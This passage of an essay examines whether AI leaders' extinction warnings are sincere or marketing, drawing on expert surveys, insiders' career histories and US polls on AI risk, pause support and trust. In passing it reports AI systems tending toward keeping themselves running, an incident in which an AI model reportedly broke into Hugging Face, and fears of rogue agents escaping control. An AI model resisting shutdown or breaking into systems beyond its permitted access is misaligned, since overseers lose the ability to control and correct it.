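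Safety researchers were the most worried group in Field's survey. Their average agreement with the statement that catastrophic risks are overstated was 1.57, far below everybody else's. Andreessen would attribute this to their pay, since a safety researcher needs a danger to study, but people who fear AI could equally be choosing safety research. Field also found that the least worried respondents knew least about the arguments. About 63 per cent of his sample had never heard of instrumental convergence, the idea that advanced AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue the same sub-goals, such as keeping themselves running, or had heard only the name. He concludes that safety researchers should explain their concepts better. But people also read up on what already frightens them, and with about seven safety researchers in the sample, there is no way to tell whether the knowledge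 or the worry came first.

### A panel of experts and a panel of forecasters

In late 2025, Saeri, Graham and colleagues surveyed 272 experts in three rounds on 24 kinds of AI risk for *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026). They used the Delphi method, in which experts give anonymous ratings, read one another's reasons and then revise. For 18 of the 24 risks, the panel's average estimate of the chance of catastrophe within five years was more than 10 per cent if companies and governments took no new precautions. The highest average was 21.5 per cent, for AI systems with dangerous capabilities such as deception or weapons design.

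These figures sound worse than anything from AI Impacts, but "catastrophe" here means something much smaller than extinction. More than a million deaths would qualify, as would a financial loss of more than $100 billion, which a single bad hurricane can cause. Environmental harm and unemployment are among the risks that stayed above 10 per cent even when the experts assumed practical precautions. The study is good evidence that people who work on AI risk expect serious trouble soon. It provides little evidence about human extinction. It also provides little evidence about the views of people with no stake in the subject, because the panel included many specialists in AI safety and governance, though the Commonwealth Bank of Australia, which funded the study, has no obvious reason to want a frightening answer.

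The survey evidence most favourable to the sceptics comes from a 2022 forecasting exercise, which Grace and colleagues cite. Its organisers asked participants how likely AI was to drive humanity extinct by 2100. The median answer was 4.75 per cent among the 15 specialists in existential risk and 3 per cent among the AI experts. Among the 88 "superforecasters", who had a record of unusually accurate predictions but no career in AI or AI risk, it was 0.38 per cent, about an eighth of the AI experts' figure.

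The superforecasters' answers can be read as the judgement of the only disinterested group or of the group that knew least about AI. They answered before ChatGPT came out, and superforecasters earn their reputation on questions that resolve within a few years, whereas this one asked about the rest of the century. Expert opinion may also have changed since then. In 2023, 35 per cent of AI Impacts respondents said that slower progress would make them most optimistic about the future, and 39 per cent said faster progress would. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported on a new survey in which more than half of the AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. The samples and questions differ, so the size of any shift is uncertain.

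### What they said before they had companies

Alexander's second argument is that the executives were afraid long before they could profit from it. His best example is Dario Amodei, who discussed strategy towards superintelligence with Yudkowsky and others in a 62-page record dated 27 October 2013. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic existed then, and Amodei did not work in the technology industry, so he had nothing to sell. The discussion shows only that he took the subject seriously, not that he held his present view of the odds.

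Amodei's record from 2017 is in some ways more informative. Then an OpenAI employee, he told the careers podcast 80,000 Hours that he worked mainly on safety and hoped that the organisations building AI could learn to cooperate. The same year, he hired Page Hedley, a former public-interest lawyer, to advise OpenAI on policy and ethics. Hedley gave the executives a presentation on how to avoid a "catastrophic" arms race, perhaps through a coalition of laboratories that would work with an international body. By Hedley's account, Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, kept returning to how the company could raise more money and win. When Amodei called for a slowdown in 2026, he was repeating in public what his adviser had proposed in private nine years earlier, when it could not have impressed customers.

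The cases of Altman and Musk are weaker. Altman published his post about machine intelligence in February 2015, before he co-founded OpenAI that December. But he was not disinterested, because he was about to set up an AI laboratory and already ran Y Combinator, a firm that invests in start-ups. Musk was publicly comparing AI to nuclear weapons by 2014, also before OpenAI. But in 2023 he both signed the letter asking for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models and founded xAI, which was far behind its competitors. A pause would have helped it catch up. Someone who knew only about 2023 could reasonably suspect that he signed for that reason, though the timing doesn't prove it.

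These histories are strong evidence against the version of the hype explanation in which companies made up the danger once they had something to promote. A warning in 2026 could still be exaggerated. The histories also suggest that the frontier companies contain so many frightened people because frightened people founded them and hired others who agreed. In 2017, OpenAI's safety team consisted of Amodei and Paul Christiano, who had already been writing about AI risk.

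### Three prizewinners

Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun shared computing's highest award in 2018 for work on deep learning, the technique behind today's AI. They know the technology about equally well, so their differences are interesting.

Hinton left Google in May 2023 and has since put the chance of catastrophe at 10 to 20 per cent, though Alexander quotes him giving figures from 10 to 50. Bengio, a professor in Montreal, began campaigning on AI risk the same year. LeCun, the one of the three who now runs an AI company, says he isn't worried.

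Alexander counts Hinton and Bengio as independent, saying that neither was affiliated with a major AI company. But Hinton had only just resigned from one after about ten years, and Bengio had co-founded a start-up, Element AI, which he and his partners sold in 2020. Neither fact makes their warnings suspect, because Hinton was 75, already famous and rich enough to retire, and Bengio had tenure. The strongest objection is that both men gained a large new audience and were probably flattered by the idea that their invention might end the world.

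The hype explanation fits LeCun poorly. If talk of extinction sells AI, he has as much reason as anyone to talk about it, yet he plays down the risk. The tobacco comparison fits him better, but he may also be right, and he held the same opinion for years as a scientist at Meta. Three people are too few to establish a correlation, and Amodei, Altman and Hassabis, who also have companies, all warn about the risk.

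### Coxon's resignation and Hubinger's reply

Jacob Coxon, 27, resigned in September 2026 after three years of training large models, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. In posts reproduced in Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026), he accused both companies of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence", meaning machines that are far more capable than people and can design better machines. "This is not a marketing stunt," he wrote, adding that executives, if anything, tone down their fears for the press.

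Evan Hubinger replied within a couple of hours, "Jacob is correct here". The post became notorious for its estimate of more than 10 per cent within a decade, which is much more alarming than the same number in the AI Impacts survey, where most questions set no time limit. But Hubinger also wrote that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for solving alignment for superintelligence, which means making sure that it does what people want, and was "not clearly on track" to find one. He leads the team responsible for that work. A company advertising its product might well call it frighteningly powerful, but would not usually add that it does not know how to make the product safe, especially weeks before a share sale.

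Several colleagues and competitors backed them. Anna Wang of Anthropic, who had also worked at Google DeepMind, said the fear was common among her peers. Neel Nanda, a DeepMind researcher, put the chance of extinction at 10 per cent or more and called that "ridiculously high", according to The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*. Drake Thomas of Anthropic wrote that he would burn his shares "in a heartbeat" for a 1 per cent better chance of survival. Zeteo asked whether he and his colleagues would still feel that way once the shares had made them rich, which is a fair question because the sacrifice Thomas described was hypothetical.

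Alexander thinks Coxon probably gave up millions of dollars in equity, although departing employees can usually keep the shares they have already earned. Kokotajlo, who now puts the chance that AI kills everyone at about 80 per cent, took a similar risk with his $2 million.

### How far the careers support Alexander

The evidence is strong on the narrow question of whether people inside the companies believe what they say. Some said it in private before they had any money at stake, and others have kept saying it after giving up the money. A coordinated deception is very unlikely to explain both.

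Alexander also makes the broader claim that people at AI companies are no more likely to raise the alarm than people who left or never joined. The surveys fit this claim for ordinary researchers, but nobody has tested it for the frontier companies. Most of the outsiders he names are former insiders. Christiano, Kokotajlo and Coxon all worked at OpenAI. Axios reported in September 2026 that Christiano had joined OpenAI's board and safety committee, so he was already back when Alexander listed him among those who had left. His views had not softened, and *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) quotes him on a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control "in the very near term".

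Former employees no longer have a salary to protect, so their estimates are good evidence against reporting bias. Those estimates are much weaker evidence against knowledge bias, because resigning doesn't undo years spent among like-minded colleagues. The academics in the surveys formed their opinions outside the companies, and their estimates are lower than Kokotajlo's but well above zero.

Experts can also profit from leaving an AI company. Amodei left OpenAI and co-founded Anthropic, a rival with a reputation for safety. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, resigned in May 2024 amid disputes over safety and started a company called Safe Superintelligence. Jan Leike resigned from OpenAI the same month, complaining that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", and went to Anthropic. All three may be sincere, but they still had a stake in AI after they left. Hinton's departure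 is more persuasive, and so is Kokotajlo's, since he went on to found a non-profit. Even a non-profit has to raise money, though, and some of the investors who fund independent safety groups made their fortunes in technology.

People who leave might also gain fame. Lichtenberg (2026) compares the audiences for three departures in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*. Coxon's resignation post drew more than 100 million views within days, and he was on CNN the following evening. Leike's had drawn 6.1 million. When Mrinank Sharma left Anthropic's safeguards team in February 2026 with the warning that "the world is in peril", about a million people saw it in the first two days. Lichtenberg attributes most of the difference to timing, because Americans had turned against data centres in the meantime. Coxon could hardly have counted on that, and giving up shares in the industry's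 most eagerly awaited flotation would be an expensive gamble on getting attention.

A subtler problem is that the public hears only about certain resignations. An engineer who leaves Anthropic because he finds the talk of extinction silly does not write a post that 100 million people read, and no newspaper reports his departure. Alexander says there are dozens of people like Coxon and Kokotajlo, and he may well be right, but nobody has counted the people who left unworried.

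## What polls show about belief in the risk

Few Americans think there is no risk that AI will destroy humanity. In a September 2026 poll for the news site Politico, Public First asked 2,064 Americans how great the risk was. According to The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026), 17 per cent called destruction "almost certain", 20 per cent called the risk "significant" and 26 per cent called it moderate. A Chinese-language report by the Russian state outlet Sputnik, *民调：大多数美国人认为人工智能毁灭人类的风险真实存在* (2026), adds that 15 per cent thought the risk was small and 7 per cent thought there was none. The rest had no answer.

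News reports put the share who saw at least a moderate risk at either 63 per cent or about two-thirds. The three answers add up to 63, so "two-thirds" is the same figure rounded up. Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026) has the right number, but "fear" overstates the answers, since someone can choose "moderate" without being afraid. "Moderate" also doesn't correspond to any particular probability. An AI researcher who gives extinction a 5 per cent chance, the median in the AI Impacts surveys, could honestly choose it.

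Two other September polls had similar results. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released on 30 September, found that 38 per cent of Americans were very concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival, 35 per cent were somewhat concerned, and 11 per cent were not concerned at all. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reported that most Americans worry that AI models will act on their own to harm people, which is a much weaker claim than that AI could cause human extinction.

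Only a minority of Americans therefore seem to disbelieve in the risk outright. But other polls on nearly the same subject have produced figures as low as 4 per cent.

### How the question changes the answer

The clearest comparison is from April 2023, when two pollsters asked about AI and extinction in different ways. YouGov, which recruits volunteers to an online panel, interviewed 1,000 adult citizens between 7 and 11 April. Of these, 46 per cent were very or somewhat concerned that AI would "cause the end of the human race on Earth", and 44 per cent thought this at least somewhat likely. On 14 April, the research group Rethink Priorities asked 2,444 adults which threat was most likely to cause human extinction. Four per cent chose AI, while 42 per cent chose nuclear war.

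The results differ because of how the questions were asked, not because 40 per cent of the country stopped worrying about AI in those few days. YouGov asked about each threat separately, so respondents could say they were concerned about as many as they liked. One in ten was at least somewhat concerned about all nine. AI came fifth, behind nuclear weapons and world war (66 per cent each), a pandemic (53 per cent) and climate change (52 per cent). When people can choose only one threat, one that most of them rank fifth gets very few votes, even if it worries them a lot.

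An open question is harder still, because people must think of an answer without a list. Even among AI researchers, only about 3 per cent named existential risk when the University College London team asked what most worried them about AI. The general public would probably not mention it much more often.

Later polls have varied just as widely. A 2025 survey by Yahoo and YouGov, reported by Android Central, asked people how likely various predictions about AI were, including some hopeful ones. YouGov (2025) asked 1,128 citizens to choose up to three likely causes of extinction. YouGov (2026) repeated its 2023 question about concern with 1,099 citizens between 31 March and 2 April. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026), in the magazine The Argument, reported on a poll of 3,008 registered voters conducted between 29 May and 3 June.

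| What people said | Source and date of poll | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival | Quinnipiac University Poll, September 2026 | 73% |
| At least a moderate risk that advanced AI will destroy humanity | The Express Tribune, on Politico's September 2026 poll | 63% |
| Somewhat or very likely that AI will destroy humanity | Android Central, 2025 | 53% |
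| Very or somewhat concerned that AI will end the human race | YouGov, March–April 2026 | 45% |
| Likely that humanity will go extinct because of AI | Jain, May–June 2026 | 27% |
| AI is among the three likeliest causes of extinction | YouGov, August 2025 | 16% |
| AI is the single likeliest cause of extinction | Rethink Priorities, April 2023 | 4% |

A campaigner who quotes the top row and a sceptic who quotes the bottom one are both quoting accurately, but neither figure is the true level of belief, because the questions measure different things.

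Part of the difference between Quinnipiac's 73 per cent and YouGov's 45 per cent comes from people with no opinion. In Quinnipiac's telephone poll, only about 2 per cent gave no answer. YouGov's online poll offered a "not sure" option, and 18 per cent chose it. Leaving those people out raises YouGov's figure to about 54 per cent, which is still some 20 points lower than Quinnipiac's. Quinnipiac asked whether AI "could potentially" threaten survival, which is easier to agree with than a statement that AI will end the human race. It also polled almost six months later, after a summer and autumn of alarming news.

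"Concerned" is also ambiguous. Some people use it to mean that something may well happen, and others to mean that it would be terrible if it did. A parent can be very concerned about kidnapping while knowing that it is rare.

### How firmly people believe it

People's answers about extinction are not always logically consistent. In the 2023 poll, YouGov first asked about the end of the human race from any cause, and 43 per cent were concerned. Yet 66 per cent then said they were concerned about nuclear weapons ending it, though that is only one possible cause. Mentioning a specific cause makes the outcome easier to picture. Something similar may have happened in the spring of 2026, when YouGov found 41 per cent concerned that "a technology" would end the human race and 45 per cent concerned that AI would. The difference is small enough to be chance, but concern about any technology should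 be at least as high as concern about AI. AI researchers made the same mistake when AI Impacts varied the wording of its questions.

In the 2023 poll, 44 per cent of Americans thought AI was at least somewhat likely to wipe out humanity. A quarter said the same of an alien invasion, and 62 per cent said it of an act of God. Some people evidently call almost any catastrophe likely when a pollster asks. Such answers may make up a good part of the AI figure, but they can't explain all of it, because it was well above the figure for aliens.

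In spring 2026, YouGov's respondents expected very little progress in AI over the next decade, yet nearly half were concerned that it would end the human race. Only 34 per cent thought that AI was already better than professionals at creating software, and 37 per cent thought it would be in ten years' time. The figures were 26 and 28 per cent for scientific research, and 12 and 14 per cent for running a business. Some of those concerned may have been thinking of AI weapons, or of a time further off, but most can hardly have reached their view through Altman's 2015 argument about self-improving machines.

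Under the hype explanation, warnings should leave the public impressed by the products. When the same respondents chose words for how they felt about advances in AI, 54 per cent picked "cautious", 47 per cent "concerned", 38 per cent "skeptical" and only 21 per cent "impressed". If the warnings are meant to sell AI to ordinary Americans, they are working badly, though they might still work on investors or corporate customers.

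Polls have found that concern about AI ending humanity is more common among people who use AI often or say they know a lot about it. In 2023, YouGov found that 63 per cent of people who used AI tools somewhat or very often had this concern, against 37 per cent of those who never used them. MarketingProfs reported that in late 2024, 49 per cent of people who said they knew a great deal about AI shared it, compared with 36 per cent of all adults. Field found a similar pattern among experts. Age may explain some of the pattern among the public, because young people rate their own knowledge of AI much more highly than older people do, and in 2023 they were also the most worried.

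### Belief without priority

Jain's poll is the best evidence on salience because it asked the same voters about both their beliefs and their priorities. Twenty-seven per cent thought AI was likely to drive humanity extinct, but only 6 per cent listed AI as one of their top two issues. A quarter of all voters thought extinction likely but did not put AI in their top two.

If 27 per cent of voters expect extinction and 25 per cent expect it without ranking AI highly, then only about 2 per cent both expect it and rank AI highly. The other 4 per cent who ranked AI highly must have had something else in mind, such as jobs, data centres or children's schooling. So even among the few voters who care most about AI, roughly two in three do not think it likely to kill everyone.

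The headline claim in Jain's article that these voters "don't care" is too strong. They had only two choices, and someone who expects extinction in eighty years could reasonably put this year's rent first. Others may think voting can't reduce the risk. In the conversation accompanying the poll, Jain and his colleague Kobe Yank-Jacobs argued that the danger stays theoretical until people notice AI's effects in their own lives. Yank-Jacobs worried that it might take a crisis to change that. Jain compared the issue to abortion. Polls had shown that voters disliked the idea of overturning Roe v. Wade, the ruling that protected abortion rights, but the political damage to Republicans became clear only after the Supreme Court overturned it.

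*Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports an October 2026 AP-NORC poll in which about 8 in 10 adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. About as many said the same of protecting workers. These results are compatible with the 6 per cent figure, because AP-NORC's respondents could call everything important, whereas the 6 per cent figure comes from a question that made people choose.

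Americans also worry more about AI's other harms than about extinction. In its spring poll, YouGov asked about 15 of these harms, showing each person ten at random. Eighty-one per cent were very or somewhat concerned about deepfakes, 80 per cent about a decline in human oversight of decisions and 76 per cent about job losses. The reinforcement of society's biases worried the fewest people, at 65 per cent, but that was still 20 points more than the end of the human race. When Quinnipiac University Poll asked people to choose between two dangers, 52 per cent were more concerned about humans using AI to harm humanity and 33 per cent about autonomous AI agents doing so. The majority view is in line with that of fast.ai, which thought a "rogue human" a likelier danger than a rogue machine.

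Worry about jobs has grown most clearly. The share of Americans who expect AI to lead to fewer jobs over the next 20 years rose from 64 per cent in August 2024 to 71 per cent in June 2026, according to Pew Research Center (2026). A truck driver in Minnesota told Ortutay and Sanders that his first concern was a line of self-driving lorries running day and night along his motorway.

These polls are some evidence against the distraction explanation. After more than three years of prominent warnings, Americans are more concerned about fakes, privacy and work than about extinction. Defenders of the explanation can reply that concern about these things would have been higher without the warnings, or that companies mean to distract legislators rather than voters, and the polls cannot rule out either possibility.

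### How fast AI should go

Americans agree much more about the speed of AI than about where it is heading. In February 2026, 63 per cent said AI was advancing too quickly, 19 per cent said the pace was about right and 2 per cent said it was too slow, according to Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026). In AP-NORC's October poll, the corresponding figures were 64, 27 and 8 per cent.

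What people want done about the risk depends on the options a poll gives them. When Politico's poll offered two, 48 per cent agreed that AI was "good enough" and that companies should pause development to reduce the risks, while 31 per cent wanted them to carry on for the sake of the benefits. Quinnipiac University Poll offered four options, and 30 per cent chose to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, while 47 per cent chose to slow down. Many people who would pick a pause over full speed evidently prefer slowing down when that is an option. CBS News also concluded that Americans want to slow AI development rather than stop it.

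Support is higher when the question makes a pause conditional on safety. Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), a survey of 2,000 adults for the Future of Life Institute, found that just under two-thirds favoured a halt until developers could show that advanced AI was safe. The institute campaigns for such a halt, and the condition "until it is safe" is hard to oppose. The figure can still be accurate, but Quinnipiac's 30 per cent better indicates how many people would choose a full stop over the alternatives.

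Smaller changes in wording may matter less. In 2023, YouGov randomly gave people one of three versions of a question about a six-month pause. Support was 57 per cent for the plain version, 61 per cent for one that mentioned the technology leaders' open letter and their fear of "profound risks", and 60 per cent for one that added the critics' reply. YouGov concluded that wording had little effect, but with only about 330 people answering each version, the test could not have detected a difference smaller than seven or eight points.

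Support also depends on the consequences of slowing down. According to Quinnipiac, 86 per cent want AI companies to have to meet independent safety standards even if this slows development, and 9 per cent are opposed. Opinion was more divided in a Politico poll that asked about falling behind other countries. Sputnik reported that 43 per cent would accept the United States falling behind to make AI safer, while 37 per cent would take the risks to stay ahead. Trump's main argument against a slowdown, that China would gain from it, therefore concerns the issue on which the public is most divided. Even so, slightly under half of adults in the AP-NORC poll thought it highly important for the government to focus on competing with China, far fewer than said so about human control.

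### Party, age and sex

In the spring of 2026, Democrats and Republicans in the United States differed little in their concern about AI causing human extinction. In a YouGov poll, 52 per cent of Democrats and 48 per cent of Republicans said they were concerned, compared with 38 per cent of independents. The table compares groups on this question and two others. The last row comes from Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which was published in March, before the September poll of the same name, and draws on 1,397 telephone interviews.

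| Share who said this | Democrats | Republicans | Men | Women | Youngest adults | Oldest adults |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very or somewhat concerned that AI will end the human race (YouGov, 2026) | 52% | 48% | 45% | 46% | 43% | 44% |
| AI is among the three likeliest causes of extinction (YouGov, 2025) | 12% | 18% | 16% | 17% | 21% | 11% |
| Very concerned about AI in general (Quinnipiac University Poll, 2026) | 49% | 28% | 32% | 44% | 35% | 31% |

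Democrats are much more likely than Republicans to be very concerned about AI in general, but less likely to name it among the three most likely causes of extinction. Fifty-six per cent of Democrats used one of their three choices on climate change, compared with 12 per cent of Republicans, so Democrats had fewer left for AI. Their lower rate of choosing AI doesn't reflect a belief that it is safer, and anyone using this question alone to judge which party fears AI more would reach the wrong conclusion.

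A gap has since opened between liberals and conservatives. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that concern rose from 42 to 61 per cent among liberals between 2023 and September 2026, while among conservatives it went from 45 to 44 per cent. Trump has dismissed the warnings, which may have made it easier for his opponents to accept them, but he has not made conservatives noticeably less concerned. In Politico's poll, 60 per cent of people who had voted for him in 2024 saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity, compared with 70 per cent of Kamala Harris's voters, and 44 per cent of Trump's voters favoured a pause.

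The parties are closer on the speed of development. In a poll for The Economist that ended on 1 June, YouGov (2026) found that 71 per cent of Democrats and 66 per cent of Republicans thought AI was advancing too quickly. Ortutay and Sanders report that few Americans think either party would handle AI better, although 67 per cent disapprove of Trump's handling of it.

The age gap in concern about AI ending humanity has disappeared. In 2023, 60 per cent of adults under 30 were concerned, compared with 30 per cent of those over 65. By spring 2026, the figures were 43 and 44 per cent. Each group contained only two or three hundred people, so any one figure could be off by eight or nine points, but a 30-point gap is unlikely to vanish by chance. The question also appeared in a slightly different context in the 2023 poll.

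Young people's concern about AI has continued to rise, according to *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (McClain and Park, 2026), and work is a large part of the reason. In Quinnipiac's March poll, 81 per cent of the youngest generation expected AI to reduce the number of jobs, a higher share than in any older generation. Perhaps this more immediate worry has drawn young people's attention away from extinction, which would be the reverse of the distraction explanation.

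Women are more likely than men to be very concerned about AI in general, but on extinction the two are almost level.

### Other countries

People in English-speaking countries tend to be more alarmed about AI than people elsewhere. In 2024, the polling company Ipsos asked people in 32 countries whether products and services that use AI have more benefits than drawbacks. Eighty-three per cent agreed in China, compared with just under half in Great Britain, 40 per cent in Canada and 39 per cent in the United States.

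This question is about everyday products, and someone who enjoys a chatbot might still think its successors could be dangerous. The figures are also two years old. Ipsos's online respondents in China are more urban and better educated than the general population, but that does not easily explain a gap of more than 40 points. American polls are therefore a poor guide to what the world thinks of AI. Anyone who argues that company warnings are the main cause of public unease would also need to explain why unease differs so much between countries where people can read the same warnings. Local experience of technology, trust in government and newspaper coverage probably all matter.

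### Before and after the autumn of 2026

American unease about AI rose sharply between late 2022 and mid-2023, then levelled off. Pew has asked since 2021 whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes people more excited or more concerned. The share who were more concerned was 37 per cent in November 2021 and 38 per cent in December 2022, just after the release of ChatGPT. By the summer of 2023 it was 52 per cent, and it stayed between 50 and 52 per cent in three later surveys, the last in June 2026.

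Concern about extinction has fluctuated more. YouGov's figure fell from 46 per cent in April 2023 to 36 per cent in late 2024. It was rising again by mid-2025, and by spring 2026 it was 45 per cent, almost the same as three years earlier, although AI had improved greatly in that time.

The first of those polls matters for the argument over motives because it found nearly half of Americans already concerned before chief executives signed the extinction statement in May 2023. Their statement therefore cannot have created that concern. The public had, however, already heard warnings from people with a stake in AI, since the pause letter, which Musk signed, came out a few weeks before the poll.

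In July 2026, OpenAI's model broke into Hugging Face, and in September Coxon resigned and Amodei called for a slowdown. Politico's pollsters began work on 13 September, the day after Amodei's essay appeared, and Quinnipiac introduced its results by referring to "recent warnings about rogue AI agents". Both polls got their high figures when the news was covering the subject heavily. Neither includes an earlier result for the same question about extinction, so neither can show by itself that concern rose.

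When pollsters repeated a question, the answers mostly changed little. In March, 55 per cent of Americans told Quinnipiac that AI would do more harm than good in their daily lives, and in September 53 per cent did, though the figure had risen 11 points in the year before March. The share who think AI is developing too fast was 63 per cent in Pew's February survey, 71 per cent in a YouGov poll in early May and 64 per cent in AP-NORC's October poll. The three pollsters worded the question differently, so their results are a poor guide to the trend, but they show no sign of a jump after September.

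The clearest sign of change is the rise among liberals to 61 per cent, but that rise is measured from 2023, so some of it may have happened before the summer. The figure for Democrats was 52 per cent in spring 2026, but Democrats and liberals are overlapping, not identical, groups.

Reactions to news can fade quickly. YouGov found 69 per cent in favour of a six-month pause soon after the open letter in 2023, but 61 per cent when it repeated the question days later. The second poll drew on a slightly different population and asked other questions first, so fading interest may not fully explain the drop. Repeating the September questions in a quieter month would help show how much of the 73 per cent was a response to the headlines. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) has the right design for this. It put the same core questions to a randomly recruited panel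 in February and March and again in June and July, which provides a baseline from before Coxon resigned. Politicians respond to what decides votes, so for them the more important figure to measure again is Jain's 6 per cent, which also dates from before the break-in at Hugging Face.

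## Whether the public trusts the companies and believes their warnings

Most Americans distrust the leaders of AI companies, but only a minority think the leaders' warnings of human extinction are marketing. In a September 2026 Quinnipiac University poll, 74 per cent had little or no trust in these leaders, including 45 per cent who had none at all. Only 3 per cent trusted them a lot. In Politico's poll earlier that month, 26 per cent said the extinction warnings were marketing. About half said the leaders believe their warnings, according to The Express Tribune.

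This is puzzling because people usually discount what a distrusted speaker tells them. Landymore (2026), in *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*, concludes that those who doubt the industry's sincerity are "a loud minority" and that the public is largely "buying what AI leaders are saying". The first conclusion is fair, but the second goes too far, because someone can think that Amodei is sincere and still think he is wrong.

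### What the 26 per cent covers

Landymore calls the sceptical answer "a marketing stunt", which sounds like an accusation of fraud. The Express Tribune describes a milder and quite specific answer, that the warnings are intended to make AI products appear more powerful or important. This is the hype explanation, and it doesn't fit someone who prefers the capture or distraction explanation. About a quarter of the sample chose neither marketing nor genuine belief, and some of them may have held one of these other views. The 26 per cent therefore covers only people who accept the hype explanation, and the share who suspect some selfish motive could well be larger.

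The question also makes it hard for respondents to report mixed motives. A respondent might think an executive is both frightened and glad of the publicity, as Serazio's version of the hype explanation allows. The respondent then has to decide which matters more, and "genuinely believe" is the more charitable answer.

The timing probably helped the executives too, because interviews began the day after Amodei asked his own industry to slow down, when he may have looked more sincere than usual. Pollsters have rarely asked about motive, so there is little to compare the result with.

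In the same poll, 63 per cent saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity, about 13 points more than the share who thought the leaders meant what they said. So at least about one in eight Americans saw such a risk but did not say that the leaders believed their own warnings.

### How many people hold both views

The two September polls each included only one of the questions, so together they give only a range for how many people distrust the leaders but think them sincere. If 74 per cent of Americans distrust the leaders and 50 per cent think the leaders believe their own warnings, at least 24 per cent must hold both views (74 + 50 − 100 = 24), and at most 50 per cent can. Roughly a third to two-thirds of Americans who distrust the leaders therefore think they are sincere.

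The belief that the warnings are marketing can likewise explain only part of the distrust. Even if everyone who chose the marketing answer also distrusts the leaders, they make up only 26 of the 74 per cent who do, or about 35 per cent of distrustful people. The rest distrust the leaders but do not think the warnings are advertising. These limits are approximate, because Quinnipiac interviewed people by telephone and Politico's pollsters worked online, but small errors would not change the conclusion.

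### Distrusting someone and believing them

People may distrust the companies because they believe the warnings. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) describes the difficulty companies face when they tell Americans that future AI could be vastly more powerful. The obvious response is "Then why are you racing to build it?" An executive who says his product might kill everyone but keeps making it gives listeners a good reason to distrust him.

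Public distrust of the companies hasn't risen with fear of extinction, which suggests that this fear isn't the main cause. In both August 2024 and February 2026, 59 per cent of Americans had little or no confidence in American companies to develop and use AI responsibly (Pew Research Center, 2026). Over roughly the same period, concern about extinction rose by nine points in YouGov's polls.

Young adults also fit this solution badly. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) reports that the share of people under 30 who trust businesses to use AI responsibly fell from 30 to 20 per cent in a year, while the share with no trust at all rose from 29 to 41 per cent. But YouGov found young people less concerned about extinction in 2026 than in 2023, and no more concerned than people their grandparents' age. Their distrust is more likely to come from worry about jobs, since the share of under-30s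 who expected AI to reduce the number of American jobs rose from 62 to 75 per cent over the same year. Gallup asked about businesses in general, though, so its respondents may have been thinking more of employers and banks than of OpenAI.

A simpler explanation is that the two polls measured different kinds of trust. Quinnipiac asked whether people trust the leaders, without specifying what they might trust them to do, while Politico asked only whether the leaders believe what they say. A person might trust the leaders to tell the truth but doubt that they are competent or that they would put safety before profit.

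Some Americans think AI companies mean well but don't trust them on safety. In March and April 2026, the consultancy Slingshot Strategies asked 1,087 adults open-ended questions and recorded their spoken answers. Its *FOCUS POLL* (2026) quotes a 75-year-old woman in New Jersey who thought many AI companies were trying to do good things but expected them to take short cuts on safety because "profit is their bottom line". Someone with her views could consistently tell Quinnipiac that she had little trust in the companies' leaders and tell Politico that they were sincere.

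One question came close to testing both kinds of trust at once. It quoted Elon Musk's claim that the danger of AI is "much greater than the danger of nuclear warheads" and asked whether people trusted him to manage the risks. Slingshot Strategies' *Americans on AI, in their own words* (2026) reports that many people took the warnings seriously, but a majority did not trust him to manage the risks. Musk is an unusual case, because people's opinion of his chatbot, Grok, depended more on what they already thought of him than on the product. Still, the answers show that people can take a warning seriously even when they distrust the person who gives it.

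People may also distrust companies mainly when the news is good. Blue Rose Research (2026), a polling firm that works for Democrats, found that voters were suspicious when government and technology industry leaders promised that AI would make the economy more productive and benefit everyone. Someone who expects companies to play down the harm they do will reject such a promise but take an admission of danger seriously, as most people would with a tobacco company. The hype explanation implies the opposite, that people should distrust the warnings.

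The difference between honesty and greed accounts for the September figures more easily than the other explanations, because it doesn't require opinion to have changed between the two polls and it matches what people say in their own words.

### Whether people raise the companies' motives themselves

A pollster who offers "marketing" as an answer may suggest an idea the respondent had never considered. Open-ended questions avoid this problem, but whoever sorts the answers then has to decide what each one means.

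Respondents to Slingshot's poll mentioned the companies' self-interest, but seldom as an explanation of the warnings. When Slingshot named six AI companies and asked whether people felt strongly about any of them, most had little to say because they didn't know enough to tell the companies apart. Those with an opinion talked about ethical conduct, privacy and surveillance, and whether companies put profit before the public good. Many of the Americans who distrust "the leaders of AI companies" may therefore be judging big technology firms as a whole rather than Altman or Amodei.

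Several people who were asked about Musk said he was contradicting himself by warning about AI while building it. A few who were asked about AI in general said that even its builders don't seem to feel in control. The first group accused Musk of inconsistency or recklessness, and the second took the builders' alarm at face value, so neither complaint amounts to calling the warnings hype.

Slingshot also told respondents that an AI executive had said AI could wipe out half of all entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years, which gave them a chance to accuse him of promoting his product. Forty-eight per cent expressed fear or firm opposition to AI replacing workers. Some called for regulation, and a smaller group thought it was already too late to stop this. Slingshot's summary doesn't list distrust of the executive's motives among the main reactions. The summary may omit some less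 common answers, but Slingshot would probably have included this one if a large share of Americans automatically heard such forecasts as advertising.

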